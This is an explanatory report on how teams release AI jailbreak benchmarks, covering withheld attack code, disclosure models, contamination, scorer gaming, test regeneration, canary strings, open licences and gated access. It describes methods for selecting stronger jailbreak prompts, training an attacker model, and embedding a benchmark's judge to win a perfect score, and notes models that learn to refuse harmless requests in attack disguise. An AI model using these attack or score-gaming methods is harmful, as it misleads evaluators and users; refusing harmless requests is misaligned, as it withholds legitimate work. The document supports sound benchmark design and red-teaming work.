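*DIPBox* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, also called DIPBox, for detecting whether someone has copied a dataset and disguised the copy. The team released the tool but not working programs for the paper's three attacks, which are methods of piracy and not jailbreaks. A pirate can alter every item, mix the stolen items with others, or train a generator that produces new items resembling the originals. The team says the paper has enough detail for readers to rebuild the attacks, and that anyone can try them on public datasets.

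Withholding the program probably stops few pirates, because almost anyone who can train a generative model on a stolen dataset can also write the program from a good description. Withholding would achieve more in a jailbreak benchmark, since many people who could use a finished prompt couldn't build the attack that produced it. If the attack is new and powerful, though, a good description may be most of what a skilled attacker needs.

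### Evidence from software security

Software security is the natural place to look for evidence, because people have argued for decades about whether to publish software flaws. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2005 article by Rescorla found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws makes software substantially better. That is a reason not to assume disclosure has benefits, but it doesn't measure how many attacks follow the publication of a working exploit.

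Much of the other work they cite on disclosure policy is theoretical. In a 2008 model by Arora, Telang and Xu, a coordinator decides how long to keep a flaw secret while the vendor decides when to patch it. The best deadline is long enough to write a patch and short enough to make the vendor hurry. In practice, 90 days became the usual deadline. A 2019 model by Canann adds attackers who spend resources searching for flaws. There, disclosure helps only if searching takes so few resources that attackers would attack regardless, and if enough users install the patch.

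Settling the question for benchmarks would require counting attacks that use a benchmark's prompts, before and after its release. Neither Maple and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues base their decision on such a count. The companies that host models could best make one, since most jailbreak attempts happen in private conversations on their servers.

Landolt and colleagues present a mathematical model of how an AI company should release a new AI model that is good at finding software flaws. Their work covers the release of AI models rather than benchmarks, but benchmark teams must also decide whether to give defenders a head start.

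In the model, the company can release to everyone at once, give the defender exclusive access for a number of weeks, or release to nobody. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the shipped patch. Each week, each side attempts one step, which succeeds with a probability that depends on that side's AI model. If a step succeeds with probability *p* each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average.

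For a single flaw, the estimated probabilities for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, give these averages:

- An attacker with the new model: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks to a working exploit
- A defender with the new model: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 weeks to a shipped patch
- An attacker who still has the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6: 1/0.22 + 1/0.14 ≈ 11.7 weeks to a working exploit

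The attacker usually finishes first if both sides get the new model at the same time, but the defender does if the attacker has only the older model. Landolt and colleagues solve the full game for two flaws and find that the best head start is 24 weeks, which lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. They also cite Mozilla, which reportedly had early access to Mythos Preview and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release.

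The result depends on several assumptions:

- The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got.
- The attacker's gain equals the defender's loss, so the attacker cares only about doing damage.
- The contest covers one release and ends after 48 weeks.
- All defenders act as one, and nobody leaks the model during the head start.
- The weekly probabilities are estimates from GPT-5.1, which played five security experts and read benchmark results.
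- Each week of delay costs the company 0.05, on a scale where a week's full exposure to an exploit costs 1.

Landolt and colleagues found no public data on the cost of delay, so they picked a value from a range where a limited head start had already been the best choice in a trial run. However, they report that some head start remains best at all the costs they examined for the Mythos release.

They also say that the attacker is ready before the defender ships, but their estimates support this only from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. With GPT-4o on both sides, the same sum gives the attacker about 39 weeks and the defender about 35. The attacker's lead therefore depends on GPT-5.1's assessment of the newer models.

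The useful idea for benchmarks is to give developers the attacks first, while they can still respond, and release them to the public later. The 24-week figure doesn't apply, because retraining a model is a different job from patching a program, and a benchmark doesn't make attackers better at everything else. No delay would protect copies that nobody updates, so a head start protects hosted models much more than downloaded ones.

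### How developers can train on a public test

Safety tests are especially easy to learn, whether a developer trains on them deliberately or accidentally includes them in data from a web crawl. The right response in a test of refusals is nearly always the same, so a model only has to recognise the kind of prompt, whereas to cheat on a mathematics test it has to memorise a separate answer for each question.

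Hiding a random seed gives little protection when the attack code and parameters are public, because a model that learns to refuse prompts made with other seeds will probably refuse the official prompts too.

Such training can be legitimate, because a model that has seen many different attacks may become harder to break. That is the purpose of the DACE training method mentioned earlier. The training becomes a problem if the model learns to refuse the disguise rather than the harmful request inside it. One way to tell is to put a harmless request in the same disguise and see whether the model still refuses.

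Maple and colleagues found that three of the five larger systems in their benchmark gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain prompts. They suggest that the systems may have learned to spot jailbreaks, may really be robust, or may have failed to understand the disguised requests, and that the scorer may have made errors. If the systems did learn to spot jailbreaks, keeping the benchmark's selection of attacks secret couldn't have prevented it, because the attacks came largely from public research.

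Developers can exploit a public scorer more directly. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer can put a copy of the benchmark's judge model inside the product, run every draft answer past it, and replace any flagged answer with a refusal. The benchmark then applies the same judge to answers that have already passed it, so the product gets a perfect score.

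A filter like this can make a product safer, since it blocks the unsafe answers that the judge detects. But it makes the benchmark a less accurate measure of safety. The product still sends out the unsafe answers that the judge misses, and the benchmark doesn't count them because it uses the same judge.

*DIPBox* has some experimental evidence on this point, though for a different kind of scorer. Dong and colleagues gave simulated pirates full knowledge of how the tool measures similarity and let them optimise against it. Some got past it, usually by making the stolen data less useful or by using more computing power. One method was to discard the samples the auditor was most likely to check. This worked only if the pirates discarded enough of them, and the number needed depended on a threshold that the auditor sets privately. That supports the compromise MLCommons chose for its own scorer,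 whose thresholds are private.

### BenchRisk: scoring how long a benchmark stays useful

McGregor and colleagues also built BenchRisk, which scores benchmarks on how far people can rely on them. They studied 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users, along with 196 countermeasures. Each potential failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and a starting likelihood of 1, and its risk is the product of the two. A benchmark earns points for each reduction in risk.

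For example, developers might run a benchmark as often as they like and adjust their model until it passes. BenchRisk gives this a severity of 0.8. Restricting these runs reduces the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

One of the five overall scores rates longevity from 0 to 100. AILuminate, with its private official prompts, scored 75. The private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, scored 52. None of the others scored above 28. MLCommons' version 0.5 scored 21, and the public version of ARC-AGI scored 9.

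These scores are weak evidence that secrecy works, because BenchRisk awards longevity points for secrecy. The risk reductions are expert estimates, and when five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, they agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement). BenchRisk also isn't fully independent of MLCommons, because one of its authors worked on AILuminate, as the paper discloses. Maple and colleagues cite BenchRisk in support of their own secrecy, but the two papers share several authors.

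To look for an effect of secrecy, McGregor and colleagues compared how quickly AI systems caught up with people on the seven benchmarks that were at least a year old and reported a human score. Scores on the private ARC-AGI test rose most slowly between 2019 and mid-2024. But they acknowledge that seven benchmarks are too few to draw conclusions from, and ARC-AGI may have lasted because its puzzles were hard for the models of the time. Models have since caught up on ARC-AGI too, so a test can become too easy even if secrecy keeps it out of the training data.

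McGregor and colleagues also accept that making a benchmark last longer has drawbacks. Researchers may make faster progress with a benchmark they can download and inspect, and BetterBench, another system for rating benchmarks, gives credit for accessible test data. McGregor and colleagues recommend their countermeasures only for benchmarks that people will use to make real decisions, such as which model to deploy.

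### Regenerating the test

A team can also replace its test items before developers have much chance to train on them. Zhang and colleagues designed JBDistill for this purpose. It starts with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, an existing benchmark, and uses published attack programs to turn each request into many attack prompts. It then tests these prompts on small development models to find which ones work, and a selection rule picks 500 for the benchmark. Every model tested gets the same 500 prompts, so the scores are comparable. The team can rerun the process whenever it wants a new version.

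The selection rule has a large effect on the result:

| How the prompts were chosen | Attack success rate | Pairs of models that the test can tell apart | Share of the 200 requests included |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, for comparison | 18.4% | 75.6% | 100% |
| At random from the pool | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| Highest success on the development models | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each request in turn | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |
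| Best prompt for each request, then highest success overall | 80.3% | 75.6% | 100% |

The third column counts two models as distinguishable if their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. The strongest set of prompts distinguishes fewer models than a random draw does, because a test that nearly every model fails gives little information about which is safer. A team that mainly wants to compare models might therefore do better with the rule that picks prompts for each request in turn.

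The paper contradicts itself on how well the strongest set works. Zhang and colleagues say it succeeded more than 60% of the time on every model they held out, but they report 7.0% for one variant of Llama 3 in another table.

To test renewal, ten models were ranked again on a newly generated benchmark that contained none of the original prompts. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.822, with 4 of the 45 pairs of models changing order. A team could therefore replace the test without making old results meaningless.

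It is less clear whether renewal defeats contamination. The main experiments don't test this directly by training a model on one version and checking whether its score also improves on the next. The stable rankings are a reason for some doubt. If two versions use the same 200 requests and attacks, they may be similar enough that training on one helps with the other. New requests and attacks in each version would make this less likely. Zhang and colleagues found that adding attacks and development models also made the benchmark more effective.

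Zhang and colleagues consider it safe to release their code because the attacks in it are already public, but they overlook their finding that selection makes a collection of public attacks much stronger. Regenerating the benchmark with public code may therefore reduce contamination while giving attackers a better tool. A team worried about both could keep the selection code and the current version private, and publish each version after retiring it.

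### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique piece of text, often a long random code, that a team puts in its benchmark files. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) explains its two uses. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. And if a model produces the string, it almost certainly saw the benchmark or a copy of it during training. BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, includes a canary string.

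Canary strings help developers who want to keep the test out of their training data, but a developer who wants a higher score can delete the string and train on the rest. BIG-Bench scored only 22 for longevity in BenchRisk.

The canary string can also get lost by accident when someone copies the test items into a new dataset without the file that contains it. Such copying is common enough to matter. Dong and colleagues compared eight public collections of brain scans and found that images from one also appeared in four others, with overlaps of 49% to 100%. A canary that appears only in a benchmark's README file will probably be lost in this kind of repackaging.

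A model's failure to produce the canary is weak evidence that it did not train on the benchmark. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) studies a related technique, in which researchers plant fake secrets in training data to see whether a model will leak them. Whether the model reproduced a secret depended heavily on how the researchers had embedded it in the surrounding text. A few copies very late in training could also leave a stronger trace than many more copies early on. These were privacy tests on fine-tuned models, so the details may not apply to benchmark canaries, but a model could plausibly learn from a benchmark without repeating its canary.

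Adding a canary takes almost no effort and is worth doing even for a gated dataset, in case a recipient leaks the data. The team should put the string in every record, not just once per file, in a separate field that the harness doesn't send to the model.

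## Apache 2.0 for code and CC BY 4.0 for data

Copyright applies automatically to original code and text, so others may not copy, change or share the work without permission unless an exception such as fair use allows it. A licence gives everyone that permission in advance. In its 2024 release, MLCommons used Apache 2.0 for software and CC BY for everything else. This pairing is a good default for any part of a safety benchmark that a team is willing to make public, but neither licence protects the material from attackers, and a few kinds of file don't clearly fit either one.

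### What Apache 2.0 permits and requires

*The Apache License, Version 2.0* (Apache Software Foundation, 2004) gives every recipient a free, worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence to copy, change, publish and sublicense the work.

Under Apache 2.0, everyone whose work is in the program grants permission to reuse it. Anything an outsider submits for inclusion also falls under the license unless they state otherwise, whether it arrives through a formal code change, a mailing list or an issue page. Benchmark maintainers who invite people to submit new attacks should therefore warn them that anyone may reuse an accepted attack, and shouldn't use a public issue page to collect attacks they plan to withhold.

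Apache 2.0 covers patents too. A patent gives its owner control over an invention, even when other people invent the same thing independently. Suppose a university patents a method of searching for jailbreaks and publishes its attack program under Apache 2.0. Anyone who uses or shares the program gets a free licence to the patent claims that the university's code would otherwise infringe. That licence is for the program, so a company that writes its own version of the method from the paper would probably need separate permission.

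Anyone who files a lawsuit claiming that a benchmark's harness infringes one of their patents loses their patent licences for the harness on the day they file. Their copyright licence continues.

Someone who shares the program, changed or unchanged, must:

- give recipients a copy of the licence;
- put a prominent notice in every file that they changed;
- keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices in the source code;
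- pass on the attributions in the NOTICE file, if the original came with one.

These duties apply only when someone distributes a copy. If a company loosens the scorer, runs the altered benchmark on its own model and announces the result without releasing any files, Apache 2.0 doesn't require it to disclose the change. The team may have a better remedy in trademark law, because the licence lets users use the benchmark's name only to describe where the software came from. MLCommons, for example, uses its trademarks to enforce its rules on published results.

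Apache 2.0 doesn't restrict what the code is used for. Someone who uses an Apache-licensed jailbreak program to attack a bank's chatbot may be committing a crime but isn't breaching the licence.

The Apache 2.0 disclaimer may not protect a team from liability for a dangerous release. It limits users' claims against contributors, but its wording doesn't cover claims by third parties harmed by a user. It also doesn't apply where the law requires liability, and the license lists gross negligence as an example. The disclaimer in CC BY 4.0 is likewise addressed to the user.

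### How MIT differs

The MIT licence is much shorter than Apache 2.0. Its only condition, as given in SPDX's *MIT License*, an entry in a standard catalogue of licences, is that copies and substantial portions include the copyright notice and the permission text. It has no requirement to mark changes, no express patent licence, and no statement that the permission is irrevocable. Sinclair's *Licence Profile* describes Apache 2.0 as based on similar principles to MIT, with a more developed copyright grant and an added patent licence.

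The choice probably makes little difference for a small harness with no related patents. The best reason to prefer Apache 2.0 for a benchmark is that it requires people to mark the files they change, since a small edit to a scorer can change every score.

### What CC BY 4.0 permits and requires

CC BY 4.0 is the least restrictive of the six standard Creative Commons licences. It allows people to share and adapt the material for any purpose, even commercially, if they give credit, according to Creative Commons' public summary, *Attribution 4.0 International*. The full legal text, available in AboutCode's *Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 International Public License*, has several terms that matter for a benchmark.

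Under CC BY 4.0, anyone who shares the dataset publicly must keep the creators' names, the copyright notice and the link to the original, if the creators supplied them. They must also name the licence and include its text or a link to it. They can do this in any reasonable way, such as linking to a page with all the details.

The team can also tell a user to remove its name, as far as practicable. That could be useful if someone turned the prompts into an attack kit and credited the team as required, though the licence would still allow the kit itself.

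Anyone who shares a modified version must indicate that they modified it, but doesn't have to explain what they changed. Someone who deletes the canary string from every record and reposts the data only has to mark the copy as modified.

The European Union and a few other places, including South Korea and Mexico, recognise a database right, which protects the investment in a database even if nothing in it is original. This right stops others from extracting a substantial part of the contents. CC BY 4.0 licenses this right as well as copyright, and requires credit from anyone who shares a substantial part. "Substantial" has no fixed threshold, and Creative Commons warns that several small extractions can add up to a substantial one.

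CC BY 4.0 does not license patents or trademarks. If the university in the earlier example had published its attack program under CC BY 4.0, users would have had permission to copy the code but no express permission to use the patented method.

CC BY 4.0 is irrevocable. The team can stop distributing the dataset, but everyone who already has a copy keeps the right to use and share it. The team therefore can't use the licence to recall prompts that turn out to be more dangerous than it thought. A user who breaks the terms loses their rights automatically, but regains them by fixing the violation within 30 days of discovering it. One user's violation doesn't affect anyone else's rights.

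Under CC BY 4.0, recipients may not add terms or technical locks that would stop others from using the material as the licence allows. A company can sell a test suite that contains CC BY prompts, but it can't forbid customers from copying those prompts. Likewise, a safety team that includes someone else's CC BY prompts in its own benchmark can't add a ban on malicious use to those prompts, though it can choose the terms for whatever it added.

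Apache 2.0 is looser on this point. Someone who modifies an Apache-licensed program can release the modified version as a whole under different terms, as long as they meet the licence's notice requirements. A team could therefore improve public attack code and release the result under a use-restricted licence, though anyone could still use the original code under Apache 2.0.

Many benchmark teams ask developers not to train on the test data, but CC BY 4.0 doesn't make such requests binding. The introduction to the licence only encourages users to respect licensors' reasonable requests. Creative Commons' position is that where training needs copyright permission, the licence gives it, provided that the developer meets the conditions. Where training doesn't need permission, the developer can ignore the licence. So a developer who trains on a CC BY test set and then advertises the score may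 be misleading customers, but has probably not infringed anyone's copyright.

### Why two licences

Creative Commons advises against using its licences for software, which is a reason to license the code separately from the data, even though a single licence would be simpler. CC licences have no specific terms about distributing source code and, unlike many software licences, don't cover patents. They are also mostly incompatible with the major software licences, so a programmer could have trouble lawfully combining CC-licensed code with other free software. Creative Commons has no objection to using its licences for a program's documentation.

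The case against putting everything under Apache 2.0 is weaker. The licence defines a work broadly enough to include a file of prompts, and some teams do license data this way. But it grants only copyright and patent licences and doesn't mention database rights, so a European user who wants to copy most of a large prompt collection can be less sure of having permission than under CC BY 4.0. Its conditions also suit software better than data. For example, anyone who changes a file must add a notice to it, which is awkward in a spreadsheet.

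| | Apache 2.0 | MIT | CC BY 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | Code | Code | Text and data |
| Use for attacks or for training | No restriction | No restriction | No restriction |
| What to include when sharing | Licence text, existing notices, NOTICE attributions | Copyright notice and licence text | Credit, notices, and the licence text or a link |
| Marking of changes | In each changed file | Not required | Required, in any reasonable form |
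| Patents | Licensed; ends for users who sue over the work | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Database rights | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Licensed |
| Revocation | Irrevocable | Not mentioned | Irrevocable, but ends for a user in breach |
| Extra restrictions on a modified version | Allowed | Not addressed | Can't take away rights in the original material |

### Files that are part code and part text

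An attack template is prose, but programmers often paste it straight into the attack code. It is then part of the program and comes under Apache 2.0 unless the team marks it otherwise. This is lawful, and it's fine if the team is willing to publish the template. It's still better to keep templates in a separate file, so that other researchers can credit and reuse them as text and the team can release the code without releasing templates it wants to withhold.

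Configuration files hold the settings for a run, including many of the attack parameters. Apache 2.0's definition of source code expressly includes configuration files, so they belong with the code.

Scorer prompts, the instructions given to a judge model, are ordinary text, but they work like code because changing a sentence can change the verdicts. If the team publishes them, Apache 2.0 is the better choice because it requires anyone who redistributes an edited version to mark the edited file. The scoring rubric for human reviewers can go under CC BY 4.0 with the other documentation. If the same wording appears in both, the team can offer it under both licences, since neither is exclusive.

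A benchmark team doesn't write the model responses it collects and may have no rights in them. A response might also repeat text that belongs to somebody else, and the model provider's terms may limit how customers use its output. A team that publishes responses could license "any rights we hold" under CC BY 4.0, which at least doesn't promise more than the team has.

Another option for verdicts and counts is CC0, Creative Commons' tool for giving up copyright and related rights as far as the law allows. Creative Commons sees good reasons to consider it for scientific data, because it removes doubt about what users may do. The disadvantage is that users have no legal duty to give credit.

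### Random seeds, short prompts and machine-written text

A licence can set conditions only on uses that would otherwise need permission. Creative Commons explains that copyright doesn't cover facts or ideas, and that its own licences have no effect on material that isn't protected by copyright or a similar right.

A random seed such as 48213 is just a number, so anyone who learns it can use it without credit or permission, whatever licence the file carries. The same is very likely true of a single parameter value, such as a limit of twenty attempts per request. Only secrecy protects such values. If one leaks, the team may be able to enforce a confidentiality agreement against the person who leaked it, but has no copyright claim against people who read it afterwards.

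Someone who writes longer text, such as a 300-word template full of invented characters, probably has copyright in the wording. But copyright doesn't cover the trick that makes the template work, because the trick is an idea. Anyone can write a new template around the same trick, and it would serve an attacker who only wants the method just as well.

Short prompts are harder to classify because many seed prompts are one plain sentence with little room for creative choice, and countries set different standards for originality. According to Creative Commons' general guidance, civil-law countries such as France and Germany tend to look for an imprint of the author's personality, while common-law countries such as the United States tend to ask for only minimal creativity. The same sentence might therefore qualify for copyright in one country but not in another.

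A collection can have its own copyright, which covers the selection and arrangement of its items. The guidance describes two American disputes over directories. In one, an alphabetical telephone book wasn't original enough for copyright. In the other, an organised directory of Chinese-American businesses was, but a competitor that copied hundreds of its listings didn't infringe because it arranged them differently.

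A benchmark of hand-picked prompts looks more like the business directory, at least if the reviewers used judgement in choosing them. One version of JBDistill just takes the 500 prompts with the highest attack success rate, which makes it look more like the telephone book. By this reasoning, a rival could copy many individual prompts and reorganise them without infringing the copyright in the selection, so long as the prompts themselves had no copyright.

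In the EU, the database right might fill that gap, since it protects investment and doesn't require originality. Whether it applies would depend on how much the team spent and what the rival took. According to Creative Commons, the United States has no equivalent right, so copying that infringes the EU right could be lawful there.

A language model may have written most of the prompts that an attack program produces. If the program rewrote a prompt automatically hundreds of times, the wording may reflect no person's creative choices, so there may be no copyright to license. A researcher who rewrote the output heavily would have a better claim. How much a person must contribute is unsettled, so a team with money at stake has good reason to ask a lawyer in the country concerned.

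Whether copyright covers a benchmark's prompts matters little to most teams. They want people to use the public files, and a clear licence lets users do so without working out whether they need one. The uncertainty matters more to a team that hopes to control its prompts through copyright, because copyright may not give it that control.

### Prompts from other people's collections

A team can license only what it owns or has authority to license. This limits what many teams can license, because they build their benchmarks heavily from material in other benchmarks.

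A hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 seed prompts. The team wrote 400 and copied 300 from a collection under the MIT licence, 200 from a collection under CC BY-NC 4.0, which forbids commercial use, and 100 from a repository with no licence. It then applied five attack methods to each prompt and published the resulting 5,000 prompts, labelled CC BY 4.0.

The label is fine for the team's own 400 prompts. The dataset can also include the 300 prompts from the MIT collection, but the team has to add that collection's copyright notice and licence text, and should mark which prompts they apply to.

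The label is misleading for the 200 non-commercial prompts. It invites a company to use them commercially, and the team has no power to allow that. A company could get into difficulty just by testing a product. Under version 4.0 the non-commercial condition can apply even to someone who never shares the data, as long as the use is one that needs permission. (Creative Commons itself recommends against non-commercial licences for databases intended for scientific use.)

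The 100 prompts from the unlicensed repository are the worst case. Being able to download them doesn't imply permission to republish them. The team might have a defence under an exception such as fair use, but it has no permission to pass on to its users.

Applying an attack to a borrowed prompt doesn't remove the licensing problem if the result still contains the original wording or a close version of it. The 300 non-commercial and unlicensed prompts would become 1,500 of the 5,000 finished prompts. Some of these may be too short for copyright protection, as discussed above, but a user can't tell which.

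The team could fix this in several ways:

- Ask the owners for permission. An academic who forgot to add a licence may well be glad to add one.
- Put the non-commercial prompts in a separate file under their own licence, so that companies can leave them out.
- Write replacements. For one-line requests this may take less time than the correspondence would.
- Publish identifiers for the borrowed prompts, with a script that downloads the text from its original home. The team then distributes no copy of the text, but the benchmark breaks if the original disappears.

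Young and Moody found no licence for some existing benchmarks, including RMCBench, whose prompts other collections have reused.

*BulkPR-Bench* (Xiong, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a coding benchmark with no safety content, shows how to handle mixed ownership. The team wrote its 581 proposed code changes for 18 real software projects, so every test combines the team's work with somebody else's. The team plans to release its own code under MIT and its annotations, file lists and code changes under CC BY 4.0. Material from the 18 projects stays under the projects' own licences. The paper lists each project's exact version and licence, and the release will include links to the licence files. The team also looked for evidence of licensing when it chose the projects, which is much easier than sorting out permissions at the end.

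The Apache Software Foundation's *license faq* describes a similar practice for software. The foundation's projects often include other people's work, so their LICENSE and NOTICE files may contain the licence texts for that work alongside Apache 2.0.

### An audit of permissive labels

Many datasets are labelled as permissively licensed but lack the legal documents that should support the label. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) call this practice "permissive washing" and measure how common it is on Hugging Face and GitHub.

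The researchers started with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, kept those with at least one "like", and added the models those were built from. They then used the models' descriptions to find the datasets behind them, and searched GitHub for Python programs that load the models. This gave them 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset to a model to an application. In 28,724 chains, all three were labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause (another short permissive licence).

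For every item in those chains, Jewitt and colleagues collected the README and any file whose name suggested a licence, notice or copyright statement. They ran the files through ScanCode, a program that compares text with a library of more than 32,000 licence texts and variants. They counted a licence as present if at least 90% of its text appeared in the files, and separately looked for a notice naming a copyright holder.

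| | Datasets | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items with a permissive label | 1,015 | 4,077 | 16,408 |
| Full licence text | 36 (3.5%) | 171 (4.2%) | 15,081 (91.9%) |
| Named copyright holder | 30 (3.0%) | 197 (4.8%) | 12,537 (76.4%) |
| Both | 23 (2.3%) | 132 (3.2%) | 12,172 (74.2%) |

Large organisations did no better. Seven of the 462 datasets and models from the sample's fifteen most-followed verified organisations included both the licence text and a named copyright holder. Anthropic's hh-rlhf, a popular dataset labelled as MIT-licensed, lacked the full licence text.

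The gap between datasets and applications probably has a lot to do with differences between GitHub and Hugging Face. GitHub users expect a LICENSE file at the top of a project. On Hugging Face, the uploader picks a licence in the dataset's description and the page displays it, so the licensing looks complete.

Jewitt and colleagues, who note that they aren't lawyers, argue that without the licence text and notices, later use may fall outside the licence and leave the user without permission. They correctly say that the conditions are enforceable, citing *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, an American case about open-source conditions, and a 2024 French appeal court ruling that awarded substantial damages for breaches of another open-source licence.

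But an incomplete release is unlikely to invalidate the licence. The duty to pass on the licence text falls on people who redistribute the work. An owner who labels a dataset "Apache 2.0" clearly intends to license it, and the short notice that the Apache Software Foundation recommends for individual files links to the licence instead of including its full text. Users can easily get the text from that link. A missing copyright holder is harder to fix, especially under MIT, because users must reproduce a copyright notice that the owner never wrote. Apache 2.0's definition of a licensed work also refers to a copyright notice in or attached to the work, so leaving out that one line creates avoidable doubt.

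The audit also measured how often copyright notices were passed on. For fully documented datasets, 16 of the 58 links to later models preserved the dataset's notice. For well-documented models, 121 of the 2,104 links to applications (5.75%) preserved the model's notice. Counting all the other application links as breaches would probably overstate the number, because the researchers identified applications by finding code that loads a model. A program that downloads a model when it runs may not distribute a copy of it, in which case it has no duty to include the notice.

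The 3.5% figure may not carry over to safety benchmarks. The audit covered datasets used to train models, and most benchmarks aren't meant for training. It also left out Creative Commons licences. Under CC BY 4.0 a link can replace the licence text, so a dataset with a label, a link and a named creator may be properly licensed without a separate licence file. The figure is most relevant to teams that put an MIT or Apache label on a prompt collection and add nothing else. The earlier review of malicious-code prompts found several MIT labels.

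### What to include in the release

These steps would fix the faults in the audit and most of those in the imaginary benchmark:

1. Put the full text of Apache 2.0 in a file called LICENSE at the top of the code repository. A summary or a badge isn't enough.

2. Add a copyright line with the year and the owner's name. Check who the owner is first, because a university or employer may hold the rights to its staff's work.

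3. Add a NOTICE file if there are attributions that every later version should carry. Put the short Apache notice at the top of each important source file, since people often copy single files.

4. Give the data its own licence file, with the text of CC BY 4.0 or a link to it. Next to it, write out the credit line that the team wants, with a link to the original dataset.

5. State in the README which licence applies to which folder, and name the folder that holds the scorer prompts and templates. Make the label on the hosting site agree with this.

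6. List every outside source of prompts or code, with its licence and its required notice, and say whether the team changed the material. In the dataset, record the source of each item in its own field. A user who needs to remove the non-commercial prompts can then do it with a filter.

7. Mark anything that the team's licence doesn't cover, such as quoted third-party text or model responses whose ownership is unclear.

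8. Download the public version from an account with no special access and check that all these files came with it. If the code and the data are on different sites, check each download separately, because a licence file on GitHub won't travel with a dataset that people fetch from Hugging Face.

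## Running a gated release

A team that withholds part of a benchmark has to decide who can have access to it. The simplest gate is an email address in the paper, and the most elaborate is a contract between two institutions. Both involve roughly the same steps: someone asks for the files, the team checks who they are and what they want, the person accepts terms, and the team sends the files and keeps a record.

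### The request form and the checks

A request form should ask only for information that could change the decision:

- the person's name, their institution if they have one, and a link to earlier work
- which files they need, and why the public ones aren't enough
- which models they'll test, and whether those models run on their own computers or someone else's
- whether they'll train any model on the files
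- who else will handle the files, and when they'll delete them

The access form needs a separate question about training. In *ADVERSA*, a study of attacks over several turns, ordinary models made poor attackers, and GPT-4 refused about 85% of the requests to write an attack. *ADVERSA* therefore fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,724 examples from three public collections (AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench) and synthetic additions. This was legitimate research, but it produced a model built to write attacks. An applicant who writes "red-teaming research" on the form could be planning something similar, or could be planning to run each prompt once and count the refusals.

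A university email address proves only that someone controls the address. *ADVERSA* gives a university address as the contact for its author, an independent researcher without institutional funding. A filter on email domains would accept this researcher whether or not an institution oversees the work, and it would reject an equally serious researcher who uses a private account. A public record of earlier research or a colleague who will vouch for the person is better evidence. To guard against impersonation, the team can reply through contact details it found itself instead of those on the form.

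One specific follow-up question is often enough to check an applicant's purpose. Someone with a real experiment in mind can easily explain which scorer they'll use and what they'll compare the result with.

### Why open licences and gates conflict

Suppose a team requires approval to download its 500 attack prompts but, out of habit, licenses them under CC BY 4.0. It approves a careful researcher, who posts a copy on a public site the next day with full credit. The licence permits this, and it gives everyone who downloads the new copy the same permission. Attack code under Apache 2.0 has the same problem.

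A gated release needs separate terms that forbid recipients from passing the files on, or the gate will control only the first download. The team should apply the open licence only to the public part of the benchmark. If it applies both to the gated files, recipients will hold a licence that allows republication and an agreement that forbids it. A court might still enforce the agreement, since people can promise not to do something they would otherwise be free to do, but leaving off the open licence avoids the dispute.

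The terms should state who may use the files and for what purpose. They should also set a deletion date, require recipients to report leaks, and limit how many examples anyone may quote in a paper.

A flat ban on sharing with third parties would forbid ordinary testing, because anyone who tests a hosted model sends prompts to an outside company. For *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody sent each prompt to five judge models through two outside services, making 33,375 calls in total. The terms should allow recipients to use services that run the tested model or the scorer, but require them to opt out of having their inputs used for training where the service offers that. Recipients should also expect some services to block the material. One judge model's provider rejected 123 of the prompts, apparently through a content filter, and 115 of those came from AdvBench.

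An agreement binds only the people who signed it, so the team can't enforce its terms against someone who finds a leaked copy on a forum. If the file carries no licence, the team may be able to get the copy removed on copyright grounds, provided that the text is original enough to have copyright (many one-line prompts may not be). If an open licence is in the same folder, the finder can cite it and leave the copy up.

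Most academic teams won't sue a recipient who breaks the agreement. They can more realistically end the recipient's access, turn down later requests and complain to the recipient's institution. A complaint has more force if the institution also signed the agreement.

### Approval, delivery and records

Two people should check each request against written criteria. The second reviewer matters most when the requester runs a competing benchmark or has criticised this one, because the team then has a motive to refuse that is unrelated to safety.

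An approval should cover particular files for a limited time. Testing the finished prompts on a new model doesn't require the attack code. Someone who only wants a score may not need any files, because the benchmark's team can run the test for them, as Dziemian and colleagues do with their full set of prompt injections.

The team can encrypt the file and send the password through a different channel. It can also put a different canary string in each recipient's copy. If prompts containing one of those strings later appear in public, the team knows whose copy leaked. A deliberate leaker can remove the string, so this mainly catches careless leaks.

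The log should record who received which version, when, and under which terms. The team needs this record to tell recipients when it corrects an error or withdraws an item. Only a few people should be able to read the log, because it lists people who hold working attacks.

### Refusals, silence and who gets left out

A refusal should come with a reason and, where possible, an offer of something less sensitive. The applicant should be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision. In a small group, that could be a colleague from another project or a member of the university's ethics board.

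Many requests probably go unanswered. "Available on request" is a promise that readers can't check when the paper comes out. *ADVERSA* sets no deadline for a reply and names no second contact in case the author moves on. It also reserves summaries of two withheld test objectives for "verified" AI safety researchers, but doesn't describe how the author verifies them.

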